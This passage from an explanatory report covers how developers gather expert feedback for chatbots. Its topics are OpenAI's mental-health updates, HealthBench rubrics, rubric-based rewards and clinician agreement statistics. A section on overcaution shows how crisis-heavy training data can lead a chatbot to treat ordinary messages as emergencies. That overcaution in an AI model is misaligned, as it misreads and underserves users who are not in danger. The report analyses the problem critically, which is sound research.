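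$$uT\varepsilon + \text{a constant}$$

where u is the most that one wrong step can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the cost is simply the number of departures from the expert's choice, u is at most 1. The same 100 steps and 1% error rate then give one expected mistake plus the constant.

This guarantee assumes that some model of the kind in training can match the expert that closely across all the situations collected, and that the number of rounds grows roughly in line with uT. The expert must also be able to recover from the model's mistakes. If one reply permanently destroys a user's trust, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

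Ross and colleagues tested the method on two video games. The expert was a human player in a racing game and a planning program in Super Mario Bros., so the experiments don't show how much the method would help with a panel of clinicians. But their argument supports collecting fresh comparisons from the current chatbot, and it also applies to whole conversations. A therapist should see the fortieth message of a conversation that went wrong because of the chatbot's earlier replies, even though the time spent reading the first 39 makes that label expensive.

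### OpenAI's mental-health update

OpenAI combined these methods in its October 2025 update to ChatGPT. The company first mapped the kinds of harm it was worried about, then measured them, reviewed its definitions with outside experts, changed the model and the product, and measured again. It wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the signs of a sensitive conversation and the ideal and undesired responses.

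The taxonomies covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Besides writing and rating replies, some of the more than 170 clinicians analysed the model's replies in detail or gave general advice. OpenAI doesn't say how many did each task, so the number who wrote the replies it wanted the model to imitate could be much smaller than 170.

In one of the company's examples, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model tells them that no aircraft can do this, acknowledges how frightened they are, offers a breathing exercise and suggests contacting a professional or a crisis line. Clinicians could reasonably disagree about how bluntly to contradict someone in that state, but the taxonomy already rules out affirming the belief.

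| | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of messages with possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Random messages per case | 10,000 | 2,000 | about 3,300 |
| Fall in undesired replies since GPT-4o, as rated by experts | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automatic score, August GPT-5 to October GPT-5 | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |
| Estimated fall in non-compliant replies in real use since August | 65% | 65% | about 80% |

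The experts judged just over 1,800 replies in all. Their results are hard to compare with the automatic scores because the experts' baseline was GPT-4o, an older model than the August version of GPT-5 used as the baseline for the automatic scores. The experts' percentages therefore include everything that changed between two generations of model. The automatic scores cover a shorter period, but they measure compliance with OpenAI's own taxonomies.

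The design of the automatic tests also favours the newer model. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models were handling badly (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). If two models each failed in one conversation out of 100, and their failures were unrelated, the older model would score 0% on a test made up only of its own failures. The newer one would score about 99%, even though it is no safer.

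The addendum's figures are consistent with some such effect. The October version cut failures by 90% on a new mental-health test and by 95% on a new emotional-reliance test, both graded by language models. On two self-harm tests that OpenAI already had, it cut failures by 47% and 44%. But the older tests may have left less room for improvement, since OpenAI had been working on self-harm for longer. The October version's accuracy on a general-knowledge test also fell from 46% to 44%, though nothing ties that drop to the mental-health training.

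The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable 71–77% of the time, and some of that agreement would have arisen by chance. So for roughly a quarter of the judgements, the model had no single expert answer to learn from. OpenAI does not say how it resolved these disagreements or whose view prevailed.

The update doesn't measure the effect of the experts' feedback itself. OpenAI rewrote its policies, retrained the model, rerouted some conversations to safer models and added hotlines and reminders to take breaks. To isolate the feedback's effect, it would have had to train a second copy in the same way without the clinicians' contributions and compare the two. OpenAI also set the target behaviour with help from clinicians in the same network as those who rated the results, so a bias common to that network could have gone unnoticed. Writing about a separate advisory council in *Building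 more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI says it "remains accountable for the choices we make".

### Updates since October 2025

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) later announced tests that simulate extended conversations. It also reported that a court had combined several lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding in California.

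OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a larger change made in May. A request that looks harmless may be alarming in light of what the user wrote an hour or a week earlier. A separate model now writes short "safety summaries" of this earlier context, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped decide when the model should write a summary, how much history matters and how long ChatGPT should consider it.

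In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, safe responses rose by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases where other people were in danger. The company does not give the starting rates, so the size of the gain is unclear. A 50% rise could take a model from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

An outside evaluation also suggests that models have improved. In August 2026, Transluce, an AI research organisation, published results from more than 50,000 conversations between simulated users in crisis and 77 versions of models from several companies. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours that more than 30 clinical experts helped define. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of conversations, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Other companies' models improved too, so OpenAI's panel can't account for all of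 ChatGPT's progress.

Responding to a crisis also takes more than recognising it. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research from October in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help.

### Overcaution

A training set full of emergencies can teach a model that emergencies are common. Suppose someone at risk of suicide is 20 times as likely to write "I can't do this any more" as someone complaining about homework. If half the messages in the training set come from people at risk, the probability that this one does is 20/21, or 95%. If only one message in 2,000 does, as OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, the probability is about 1%. A chatbot that assumed the training set's proportions would treat about 100 people who sent this message as suicidal for every one who was.

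Real chatbots are trained on much more than crisis messages, so the effect is probably weaker than this. But the same problem arises in theory. Balcan and colleagues find that a rule that performs badly on the chosen cases may be the best one for real inputs. A developer can mix in ordinary conversations or give them more weight. For example, it might keep every flagged message and one in 1,000 of the others, then count each unflagged message it kept 1,000 times. This restores the proportions, but it also multiplies any mistake in those few labels by 1,000.

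It also needs to test the finished model on ordinary chats. In May 2026, OpenAI checked whether its safety summaries made everyday conversations worse and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. This is reassuring about the summaries, but it doesn't measure overcaution caused by the rest of the model's training.

### The cases nobody sends to an expert

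The imaginary detector from earlier found 90 real cases in a million messages and missed ten. Experts who read only flagged messages will never see those ten. If they read unflagged messages at random, they would have to read about 99,000 to find each one. OpenAI accepts some false alarms in its monitoring to miss fewer cases, and warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change its estimates of how common such cases are.

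The cases a detector misses probably differ from those it catches. A detector trained on explicit statements may overlook hints, jokes, slang or languages it has seen less often. Detectors can miss explicit statements too. Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* reports that in February 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai found that OpenAI's health product triggered its crisis alerts inconsistently when users described specific plans to harm themselves. Those alerts are meant to protect users, not select training data, but a developer that used similar software for selection would leave some similar cases out of what its experts label.

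More labels from the panel won't fill these gaps, because the panel is being asked the wrong questions. The developer has to find the missing cases in other ways, and Transluce's evaluation shows that this can work. Transluce identified half of the evaluation's 14 behaviours only while the work was under way. One was a willingness to help with creative writing when details suggested that the story was about the user's own suicide. A detector built only from the other half, which were clinically established, would probably have missed those conversations.

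Deciding what to look for also involves values. OpenAI's category of emotional reliance covers users who seem attached to the chatbot at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Somebody has to judge how much attachment is too much, and a housebound person with few friends might set that limit quite differently from a psychiatrist. If the definition sets a low limit, the panel will receive many such conversations, all already marked as a problem.

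Developers can share that decision by involving more kinds of people before any labelling starts. For *K-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots in high-risk mental health conversations, a ten-person panel first decided what to measure. It included clinicians, researchers, AI developers and people who had been patients of human therapists or had used AI for support. The panel chose to go beyond crisis detection and assess whether a chatbot could keep a whole conversation safe and therapeutically competent. OpenAI moved in a similar direction in September 2026. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that most earlier tests had concentrated on emergencies, which left a gap in what developers knew about more ordinary conversations.

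The parent whose daughter asked for space falls into that gap. Nothing in the message would trigger a crisis detector, and the chatbot might be quite confident in its reply. Two therapists disagreed about the right answer, but a panel that received only flagged cases would never see the message. The chatbot would keep giving parents whatever view of family boundaries it had picked up from the rest of its training.

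## Recording expert judgement in a form a model can learn from

Once a case reaches an expert, the developer has to decide what to ask for. The expert could tick a box, give a mark, choose between two replies or write a page of criticism. The format affects how much of the expert's reasoning is recorded, how long the work takes and how the developer can use the result.

Suppose the man with arthritis mentions that he also takes a blood thinner. One reply gives him the general figures for a serious stomach bleed on each dose and explains that the choice depends on how much gardening matters to him, but it doesn't account for the blood thinner, so the figures understate his risk. A second reply warns him about the blood thinner and lists signs of a bleed that need urgent care, but it gives no figures and simply tells him to stay on the lower dose. A physician reads both and thinks the second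 is somewhat better, because missing the blood thinner is the more serious fault.

### Six records of one judgement

| Form | What the physician records | Work beyond reading the figures reply | Usual route into training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Unsafe" | Seconds | Trains a program that filters or penalises similar replies |
| Score | 4 out of 10 | Seconds, once the physician has learned the scale | Trains a reward model to predict the number |
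| Preference comparison | The warning reply is better | Reading a second reply | Trains a reward model, or the chatbot through DPO |
| Rubric | Five criteria with points | Long at first, none for later replies | A model checks the criteria and the points become the reward |
| Written criticism | What is wrong and how to fix it | Minutes | The chatbot revises its reply, or the developer writes new rules or cases |
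| Model answer | The reply the physician would have sent | Usually the longest for a single reply | The chatbot learns to imitate it |

If a physician gives a reply a 4, the developer learns that it is poor but not why, since a rude reply with perfect medical advice might also get a 4. Physicians also use scales differently, so a more generous colleague with the same opinion might give the first reply a 6. Asking which of two replies is better removes that problem, since the colleague would be generous to both and still prefer the same one. But a comparison doesn't record how much better the preferred reply is, or whether both have serious faults.

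One way to compare the formats is by their capacity in bits, where one bit is the most that a yes-or-no answer can convey. A comparison carries at most one bit and a ten-point score at most 3.3. Five yes-or-no criteria carry up to five, and each answer refers to a particular feature of the reply. The physician's rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Figures reply | Warning reply |
|---|---|---|---|
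| Warns that the blood thinner raises the risk of a bleed | +9 | 0 | 9 |
| Gives the yearly risk of a bleed on each dose | +4 | 4 | 0 |
| Lists signs of a bleed that need urgent care | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| Explains that the choice depends on how much gardening matters to him | +4 | 4 | 0 |
| Tells him which dose to take | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | | 8 | 10 |

The positive points add up to 20, so the figures reply scores 8/20, or 0.40, and the warning reply scores 10/20, or 0.50. These scores also depend on the wording of the criteria. A strict grader might refuse the four points for the risk figures because they are wrong for someone on a blood thinner, and the figures reply would then score 0.20. *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites earlier research on assessment in which vague criteria led raters to interpret a rubric inconsistently or rely on their overall impression.

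The physician can explain the fault in a written critique: "These figures are for people who don't take a blood thinner, so they understate his risk. Ask which one he takes, and tell him to speak to his doctor or pharmacist before changing anything. Keep the part about gardening, because that is his decision." This records the cause of the fault, the remedy and the part worth keeping. But software can't average critiques as it averages scores, so a person or another model has to interpret them first. Whether the extra detail speeds up training is an empirical question.

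A model answer shows the chatbot exactly what to write, including the tone and length, but not which parts are essential. If the physician happens to open with a sentence of sympathy, the chatbot learns to copy that as readily as the warning about bleeding.

The cost of each format depends partly on how often the developer can reuse it. The physician's comparison covers two replies, but the rubric can grade any number of new replies to the same message. Rubrics are still expensive to write. OpenAI's HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026). Assuming a physician needed five minutes per criterion, writing them all would take about 4,000 hours. At the physicists' rate, $500,000 would buy 2,900 hours.

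### From feedback to a changed model

In *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) sort feedback by what it is about and by what the developer changes in response. Observation-level feedback concerns particular cases, such as the physician's mark for the figures reply. Domain-level feedback concerns the subject in general, such as the rule that a chatbot should check a person's other medicines before discussing a dose.

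They consider only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with the answers attached. Training looks for the parameters θ, the numbers inside the model, that make the total penalty as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta} = \underset{\theta \in \Theta}{\arg\min} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} L(x, y; \theta)$$

Here D is the dataset of inputs x and answers y, L is the loss function that sets the penalty for each wrong answer, and Θ is the range of parameters the developer allows. Feedback at either of the two levels can change any of the three, which gives six combinations.

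The developer could apply the physician's rule about other medicines in several of these ways. It could add conversations in which users mention interacting drugs, which changes D. It could instead add a term to the loss, giving L + λR, where R measures how often the model breaks the rule and λ sets how much that matters. Changing Θ is harder in a chatbot. An expert can directly edit the weights of a small, transparent model, but no physician could find the right ones among a chatbot's billions.

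Chen and colleagues illustrate the choice with a lawyer reviewing a model that predicts whether people will reoffend. If the lawyer says that a minority group is under-represented, the developer can collect more data on that group or give its existing data more weight. If the lawyer says that one factor usually matters little, the developer can generate data in which that factor is unrelated to the outcome, or penalise the model for relying on it. If the lawyer has only a general sense of what the model should not do, the developer could ask a series of pairwise questions to work out the underlying rule.

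In this scheme, a preference comparison is an addition to the reward model's dataset. Reinforcement learning itself falls outside the scheme, though using rubric points as a reward resembles changing the loss, because both change the training objective. In either case, a developer usually has to translate the expert's remark into mathematics. The physician may say only that a chatbot should check other medicines. An engineer then has to choose λ, which sets how much accuracy or helpfulness to give up for that check.

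### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI developed HealthBench with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to a version of the test hosted by the UK government. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and assigned each criterion between −10 and +10 points. A reply's score is the points it earns divided by the total positive points available, as in the arthritis example.

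Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, show the effect of the weights in an emergency. A clinician asks about a patient with haemophilia who is still bleeding and whose blood pressure is falling. The model's reply mentions fluid resuscitation, which earns 7 points, but gives no specific dose for the clotting treatment, which would earn 8. It also fails to tell the clinician to call for help. That forfeits 10 points and incurs a separate penalty of 10, leaving the reply with −3 out of a possible 25. Had it opened by telling the clinician to call for help, it would have scored 17/25, or 0.68. (Ravichandran and colleagues raise a negative score to zero, while Inspect Evals does this only for the average across conversations.)

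*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries, with a median of 12 criteria each. About 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation, and the rest came from a shared set. Around 30% of the criteria described something to avoid.

Physicians can't check every criterion for every new model, so another model, originally GPT-4.1, does the grading. To see whether it grades as physicians would, OpenAI had physicians judge whether replies met 34 shared "consensus" criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) count 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 pairings of a reply with a criterion.

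GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognising when a reply meets a criterion and when it doesn't. Simple accuracy would be misleading because the physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would be 77% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the test on a sample, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.707. On a similar measure, *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.672 for physicians against one another's judgements and 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B, a newer open model.

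These results are good evidence that a model can apply the shared criteria about as consistently as a physician. They are weaker evidence about the much larger number of criteria written for single conversations, which the check left out. Scores also depend on which grader is used. *MeditronFO* graded one model itself and got a score 6.4 points lower than OpenAI's published one on the consensus criteria, but higher on the full test. A developer who trains on rubric scores is therefore training partly on the grader's interpretation of the rubric.

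OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, in 2026. It has 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries, and physicians again wrote rubrics for each case. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that the benchmark's scores include an adjustment for length. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples came from doctors trying to find the models' weaknesses, and that the hardest conversations were over-represented by a factor of 3.5. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians, while replies by physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7.

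### Using rubrics as the reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a model rather than just test it. They gathered about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions, each with a reference answer. OpenAI's models turned these answers into rubrics with an average of 7.5 criteria, so no physician wrote the rubrics in the main experiments. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, then wrote 16 replies to each question. GPT-4o-mini graded the replies, and its grades were the reward for reinforcement learning.

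The researchers tried two ways of turning criteria into a reward. In the explicit version, the grader checked each criterion and software added up the weights. In the implicit version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave the reply one mark from 1 to 10. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model on marks from 1 to 10 given without a rubric, with or without the reference answer.

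The implicit version did best. In the latest version of the paper, it shows relative gains over simple ratings of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Its advantage over ratings that used the reference answer was much smaller. A fixed list of general criteria, such as whether a reply was concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

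A smaller experiment brought in physicians' rubrics. The researchers trained the model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others:

| What the model trained on | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| Simple ratings | 23.9% |
| Ratings with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
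| Model-written rubrics, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Moving from simple ratings to the best rubrics added 12 points, but giving the grader a reference answer and no rubric added 7.8, so much of the benefit apparently came from having a good answer for comparison. Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers did about as well as the physicians' own, and the 1.1-point difference is too small to mean much in one experiment. If that holds elsewhere, a panel could write or approve answers, have a model draft the criteria, and then correct the draft.

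The test also favours rubrics, because HealthBench scores replies on the kind of criteria used in training. In the experiment, the model learned to satisfy physicians' checklists better from rubrics than from ratings, but this doesn't show that patients would have been better off with its advice.

Rubrics also made the choice of grader matter less. With simple ratings, models trained under different graders scored from 0.220 to 0.254, and with rubrics they scored from 0.250 to 0.279. Scores rose most with the weakest grader, probably because checking for a named fact is easier than judging a whole medical answer.

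### Telling excellent answers from good ones

As a chatbot improves, most of its replies begin to satisfy the whole rubric. If all its new replies to the man with arthritis mention the blood thinner and give suitable figures, they get the same score, which gives no basis for favouring one reply over another in training.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why mistakes at the top of the reward scale do the most damage. Under the formula behind DPO, with the penalty β set to 0.1, training to the theoretical optimum multiplies the odds of a reply with a reward of 0.95 over one with a reward of 0.45 by e⁵, or about 148. The trained chatbot therefore mostly writes replies from the top of the scale. If the reward model misranks those replies, further training pushes the chatbot toward the wrong ones, but mistakes among poor replies hardly matter. In the researchers' calculations,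 a reward that ranked only the best 10% of replies correctly soon came close to the ideal result.

To make rubrics better at distinguishing among the best replies, the researchers started with criteria written by GPT-4.1 and used them to score a pool of strong replies. GPT-4.1 then compared the two highest scorers, identified what distinguished them, and added or refined a criterion. Repeating this process helped the rubric make finer distinctions. In one medical case, two replies tied until a new criterion required them to mention urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one did.

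An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the original rubrics won 21.7% of comparisons against a stronger model on health answers. Refining the rubrics with one pair of good replies raised the win rate to 22.4%, and using one pair of excellent replies raised it to 26.5%. With four varied pairs of excellent replies, the win rate reached 34.4% and the model's HealthBench score rose from 0.300 to 0.351. Over-optimisation also began much later in training.

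GPT-4.1 wrote these rubrics and judged the comparisons, so the win rates measure progress toward one model's preferences. The rise on HealthBench is better evidence of improvement in medicine because physicians wrote that benchmark's criteria. Even after refinement, the rubrics matched GPT-4.1's choice between two strong replies only 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3%, counting ties as mistakes.

A panel could use the same procedure by comparing two replies that already seem good and writing down how they differ. In the arthritis case, a physician might notice that only one reply asks which blood thinner the man takes. But once both replies are accurate and safe, they may differ only in tone or in how firmly they advise him. As the panel draws finer distinctions, its values may increasingly determine which reply counts as excellent.

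### How rubrics carry values

In the arthritis rubric, two criteria concern who should decide. One gives 4 points for explaining that the choice depends on how much gardening matters to the man, and the other takes away 2 for telling him which dose to take. Call the reward w and the size of the penalty p. With the other points unchanged, the warning reply wins if

$$9 + 3 - p > 4 + w, \quad \text{or} \quad w + p < 8$$

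With the original weights, w + p is 6 and the warning reply scores higher. A physician who cares more about patients making their own choices might raise the reward to 6 and the penalty to 4. The positive points then total 22, so the figures reply scores 10/22, or 0.45, and the warning reply scores 8/22, or 0.36. The preferred answer changes even though the two physicians agree on every medical fact.

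Leaving a criterion out of a rubric can matter more than how the others are weighted. Without the criterion about the blood thinner, the figures reply would score 8 out of 11 under the original weights and the warning reply only 1. Training would then favour the figures reply despite its dangerous omission. A reply would also earn no points for suggesting physiotherapy or easier gardening tools under any of these rubrics, because nobody listed those ideas.

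HealthBench's physicians made similar choices on a large scale. According to Inspect Evals, 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context and 8% communication quality. These percentages count criteria, not points, but they suggest a strong preference for thorough answers. Borgohain and Mariathas used three language models to classify the requirements in the shared criteria as factual, procedural or normative, and about 70% were normative by majority vote. The models agreed only moderately, so the exact share is uncertain.

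Physicians don't write such thorough answers themselves. On the original HealthBench, physicians working without AI scored 0.13. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) report a similar result on a Chinese test with 30 criteria per case, where physicians' replies met an average of 10.2. An expert writing a rubric may list everything an ideal answer could contain, while one replying to a patient leaves out what seems unnecessary. A model trained on the rubric learns to include everything, even though some patients might prefer a shorter answer.

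Zheng and colleagues gave all their criteria equal weight, and they acknowledge that this doesn't reflect how serious different errors are. Equal weights are also a value judgement, since a missed drug interaction then lowers the score no more than a missing courtesy. But weights don't always change the overall result much. In an experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, the model scored 38.8% on HealthBench without importance labels in the rubrics and 37.2% with them. That average could still hide cases like the arthritis one, where a small change in weights reverses the order of two replies.

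Rubrics make these choices easier to challenge. A patient group could read the arthritis rubric and object that 2 points is too small a penalty for a reply that makes the man's decision for him. The group couldn't find that judgement in a list of preferred replies. But a published rubric may not fully describe what its writers value, since experts' stated criteria don't always predict the scores they give.

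### Showing experts what the model has learned

A developer could also show experts what the model has learned before they answer. In 2025, Cha tested a version of this in *Human as a Knowledge Augmenter in Human–AI Interaction* with 127 doctors, none of them radiology specialists. Some had to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones, and the rest had to tell pneumonia from fluid in the lungs.

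In each of four rounds, the doctors looked at seven images from the model's training data for 12 seconds each. One group also saw the correct labels, while a control group saw none. Every doctor then labelled 30 new images, and the model was retrained on those labels.

The two groups began with similar accuracy. By the fourth round, the doctors who had seen correct labels were more accurate, by 0.77 standard deviations on the first task and 1.01 on the second. The models they trained were also better, by 0.55 and 1.02. These doctors had spent less than six minutes in total looking at the examples. When Cha replaced the doctors with simulated labellers, the labellers improved but the models they trained did not improve meaningfully.

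The doctors saw correct labels, though, rather than the model's predictions, so the study supports giving experts a few reliable examples before they start. It doesn't test the effect of showing them a prediction that may be wrong, which could anchor them (pull their judgement toward the model's).

Suppose a model mislabels 10 out of 100 X-rays, and a doctor working alone would correct 8 of them. If seeing the model's answers leads the doctor to accept half of the mistakes they would have caught, they correct only 4, and the other 6 go back into the training data with an expert's approval. The model's answers might also help the doctor with images they would otherwise get wrong, so the labels could become more accurate overall while the model's mistakes became harder to remove.

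Anchoring would be harder to detect in value judgements because no later test reveals the right answer. If the two therapists had first learned that the chatbot favoured the exploratory reply, both might have chosen it, and the data would not have shown their disagreement about the parent's message. A developer can preserve each expert's independent view by recording it before showing them the model's answer. Recording any change afterwards shows whether the model helped correct a mistake or simply persuaded the expert.

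## Checking whether the experts agree

Inter-rater agreement is how much different people agree when they judge the same item. Developers often report it as a percentage. OpenAI, for example, said its clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. A percentage doesn't show whether experts disagree because of random error or different standards, and it makes agreement look better than it is.

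### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two clinicians each call 70% of replies acceptable. (This figure is an assumption, because OpenAI doesn't give the real share.) If they ignored the replies and gave verdicts at random in that proportion, both would say "acceptable" for 49% of replies and "unacceptable" for 9%, so they would agree 58% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the fraction of the distance between chance and perfect agreement that the raters actually cover:

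$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. With chance at 58%, agreement of 77% covers 19 of the remaining 42 points, for a kappa of about 0.45. Agreement of 71% covers 13, for a kappa of about 0.31. The result depends heavily on the assumed share:

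| Share of replies each clinician calls acceptable | Agreement by chance | Kappa if they agree 71% of the time | Kappa if they agree 77% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.09 | 0.28 |

Borgohain and Mariathas found that HealthBench's physicians said a reply met a criterion 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases, nearly all of which had two graders. They would agree about 65% of the time by chance, so their 77.5% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.36.

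Kappa also depends on how finely the developer divides the answers. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), annotators recorded what happened to a chatbot's claim after a user challenged it. Kappa rose from just over 0.5 to 0.67 when the researchers merged "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced". Much of the disagreement was about how far the chatbot had revised its claim, not whether it had backed down.

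*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) advises against relying on percentages to measure agreement. It recommends Cohen's kappa for two raters, Fleiss' kappa when several raters all see every item, and Krippendorff's alpha when some raters miss some items.

### Agreement on scores

When experts give marks on a scale, a near miss should count for less than a wide one. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the replies. In the version most relevant here,

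$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{replies}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{replies}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

The second term in the denominator is variation from some raters being consistently stricter than others. The third is all remaining variation, including mistakes and a rater's particular reaction to a single reply.

Krippendorff's alpha compares two amounts of disagreement:

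$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the average disagreement between experts' marks for the same reply, and D_e is the average disagreement between any two marks in the whole set. Alpha is zero when D_o equals D_e.

Alpha and the ICC can both be low even when two experts rank every reply identically. Suppose a physician gives three replies 8, 7 and 6 out of 10, and a stricter colleague gives them 5, 4 and 3. The squared gap between their marks for the same reply is always 9, while the average squared gap between any two of the six marks is 7. Alpha is therefore 1 − 9/7, or −0.29, and the ICC is 0.18. Yet the two physicians would choose the same reply in every preference comparison.

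### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

The most detailed evidence about experts comes from *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, which studied three psychiatrists. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 of them. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes calibrating together on practice replies. Then each rated all 360 replies alone, from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written them.

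| Factor | ICC for one rater | ICC for the average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
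| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

The researchers follow conventions that treat an ICC below 0.40 as poor and an alpha below 0.67 as too low to support conclusions. Every factor fell below both thresholds for a single rater. The ICC for all the factors together was 0.27, so only about 27% of the variation in marks came from differences between the replies.

Disagreement also varied by subject. Marks differed from the panel's mean by an average of 0.60 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and for those that might reinforce hallucinations, compared with 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm. The differences between subjects are modest on a five-point scale, but chance would not easily explain the gap between suicide and ADHD.

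Each psychiatrist then gave an interview of 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A, whose marks averaged 4.19, first considered whether a reply could hurt someone and generally passed it if it couldn't, even if it wasn't very helpful. Psychiatrist B, who averaged 3.76, cared most about whether the user would seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply might make someone close the chat and never try again. Psychiatrist C, who averaged 3.64, stressed the user's culture and circumstances, about which the chatbot knows almost nothing.

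The experts differed most over boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply explained the chatbot's limits. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while A's marks ranged from 3 to 5. In the interview, C reported giving high marks only to replies that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

### How much of the disagreement was principled

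The researchers conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because they held different principles, and that neither more discussion nor more raters would resolve the disagreement. The scores for boundaries are the best evidence for this. C could state a rule, had a reason for it and followed it almost without exception, which is very unlike random error.

C's marks hardly depended on A's. C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that A marked 4, and to 89% of the rest. The negative alpha is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the researchers' interpretation, which is that when one psychiatrist gave a high mark, the others tended to give low ones. The pattern resembles the strict colleague in the earlier example more than a panel with opposite tastes.

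The rubric may have caused some of the disagreement. A 2 was for replies with "No disclaimer" that overstepped into diagnosis or treatment plans, and a 4 was for replies that stated their role clearly and recommended professional care when needed. A reply that recommends a doctor but never mentions being an AI doesn't quite fit either description. If the researchers had scored the two features separately, A and C might have agreed on what each reply contained and disagreed only about how many points the reminder was worth, a much narrower disagreement over values.

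The harm scores are also in doubt. In the published rubric, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, but the researchers read C's averages of 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood as signs that C saw the most harm, and cite this as part of C's coherent outlook. If the rubric is right, C saw the least harm. It is unclear from the published account which way the psychiatrists used the scale, and if one of them used it backwards, that mistake caused some of the disagreement.

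The study also had only three raters, so what looks like a school of thought could be one person's habit. The rubric was new, and the psychiatrists rated each reply only once, so the researchers couldn't measure how consistent each psychiatrist was. The ICC falls when replies are similar in quality, and most of the average marks were between 3.5 and 4.5. The researchers call the study an existence proof and want other panels to repeat it. There is a good case that the psychiatrists differed in principle about boundaries, and a plausible one that they did on the other factors.

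Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician judging a HealthBench case explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while the criterion being applied explained 15.8%. The physicians disagreed on 28% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded. They disagreed on only about 13% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, no more than where nothing was uncertain. Developers may therefore be able to prevent some disagreement by giving experts more context, although missing information and ambiguous wording accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

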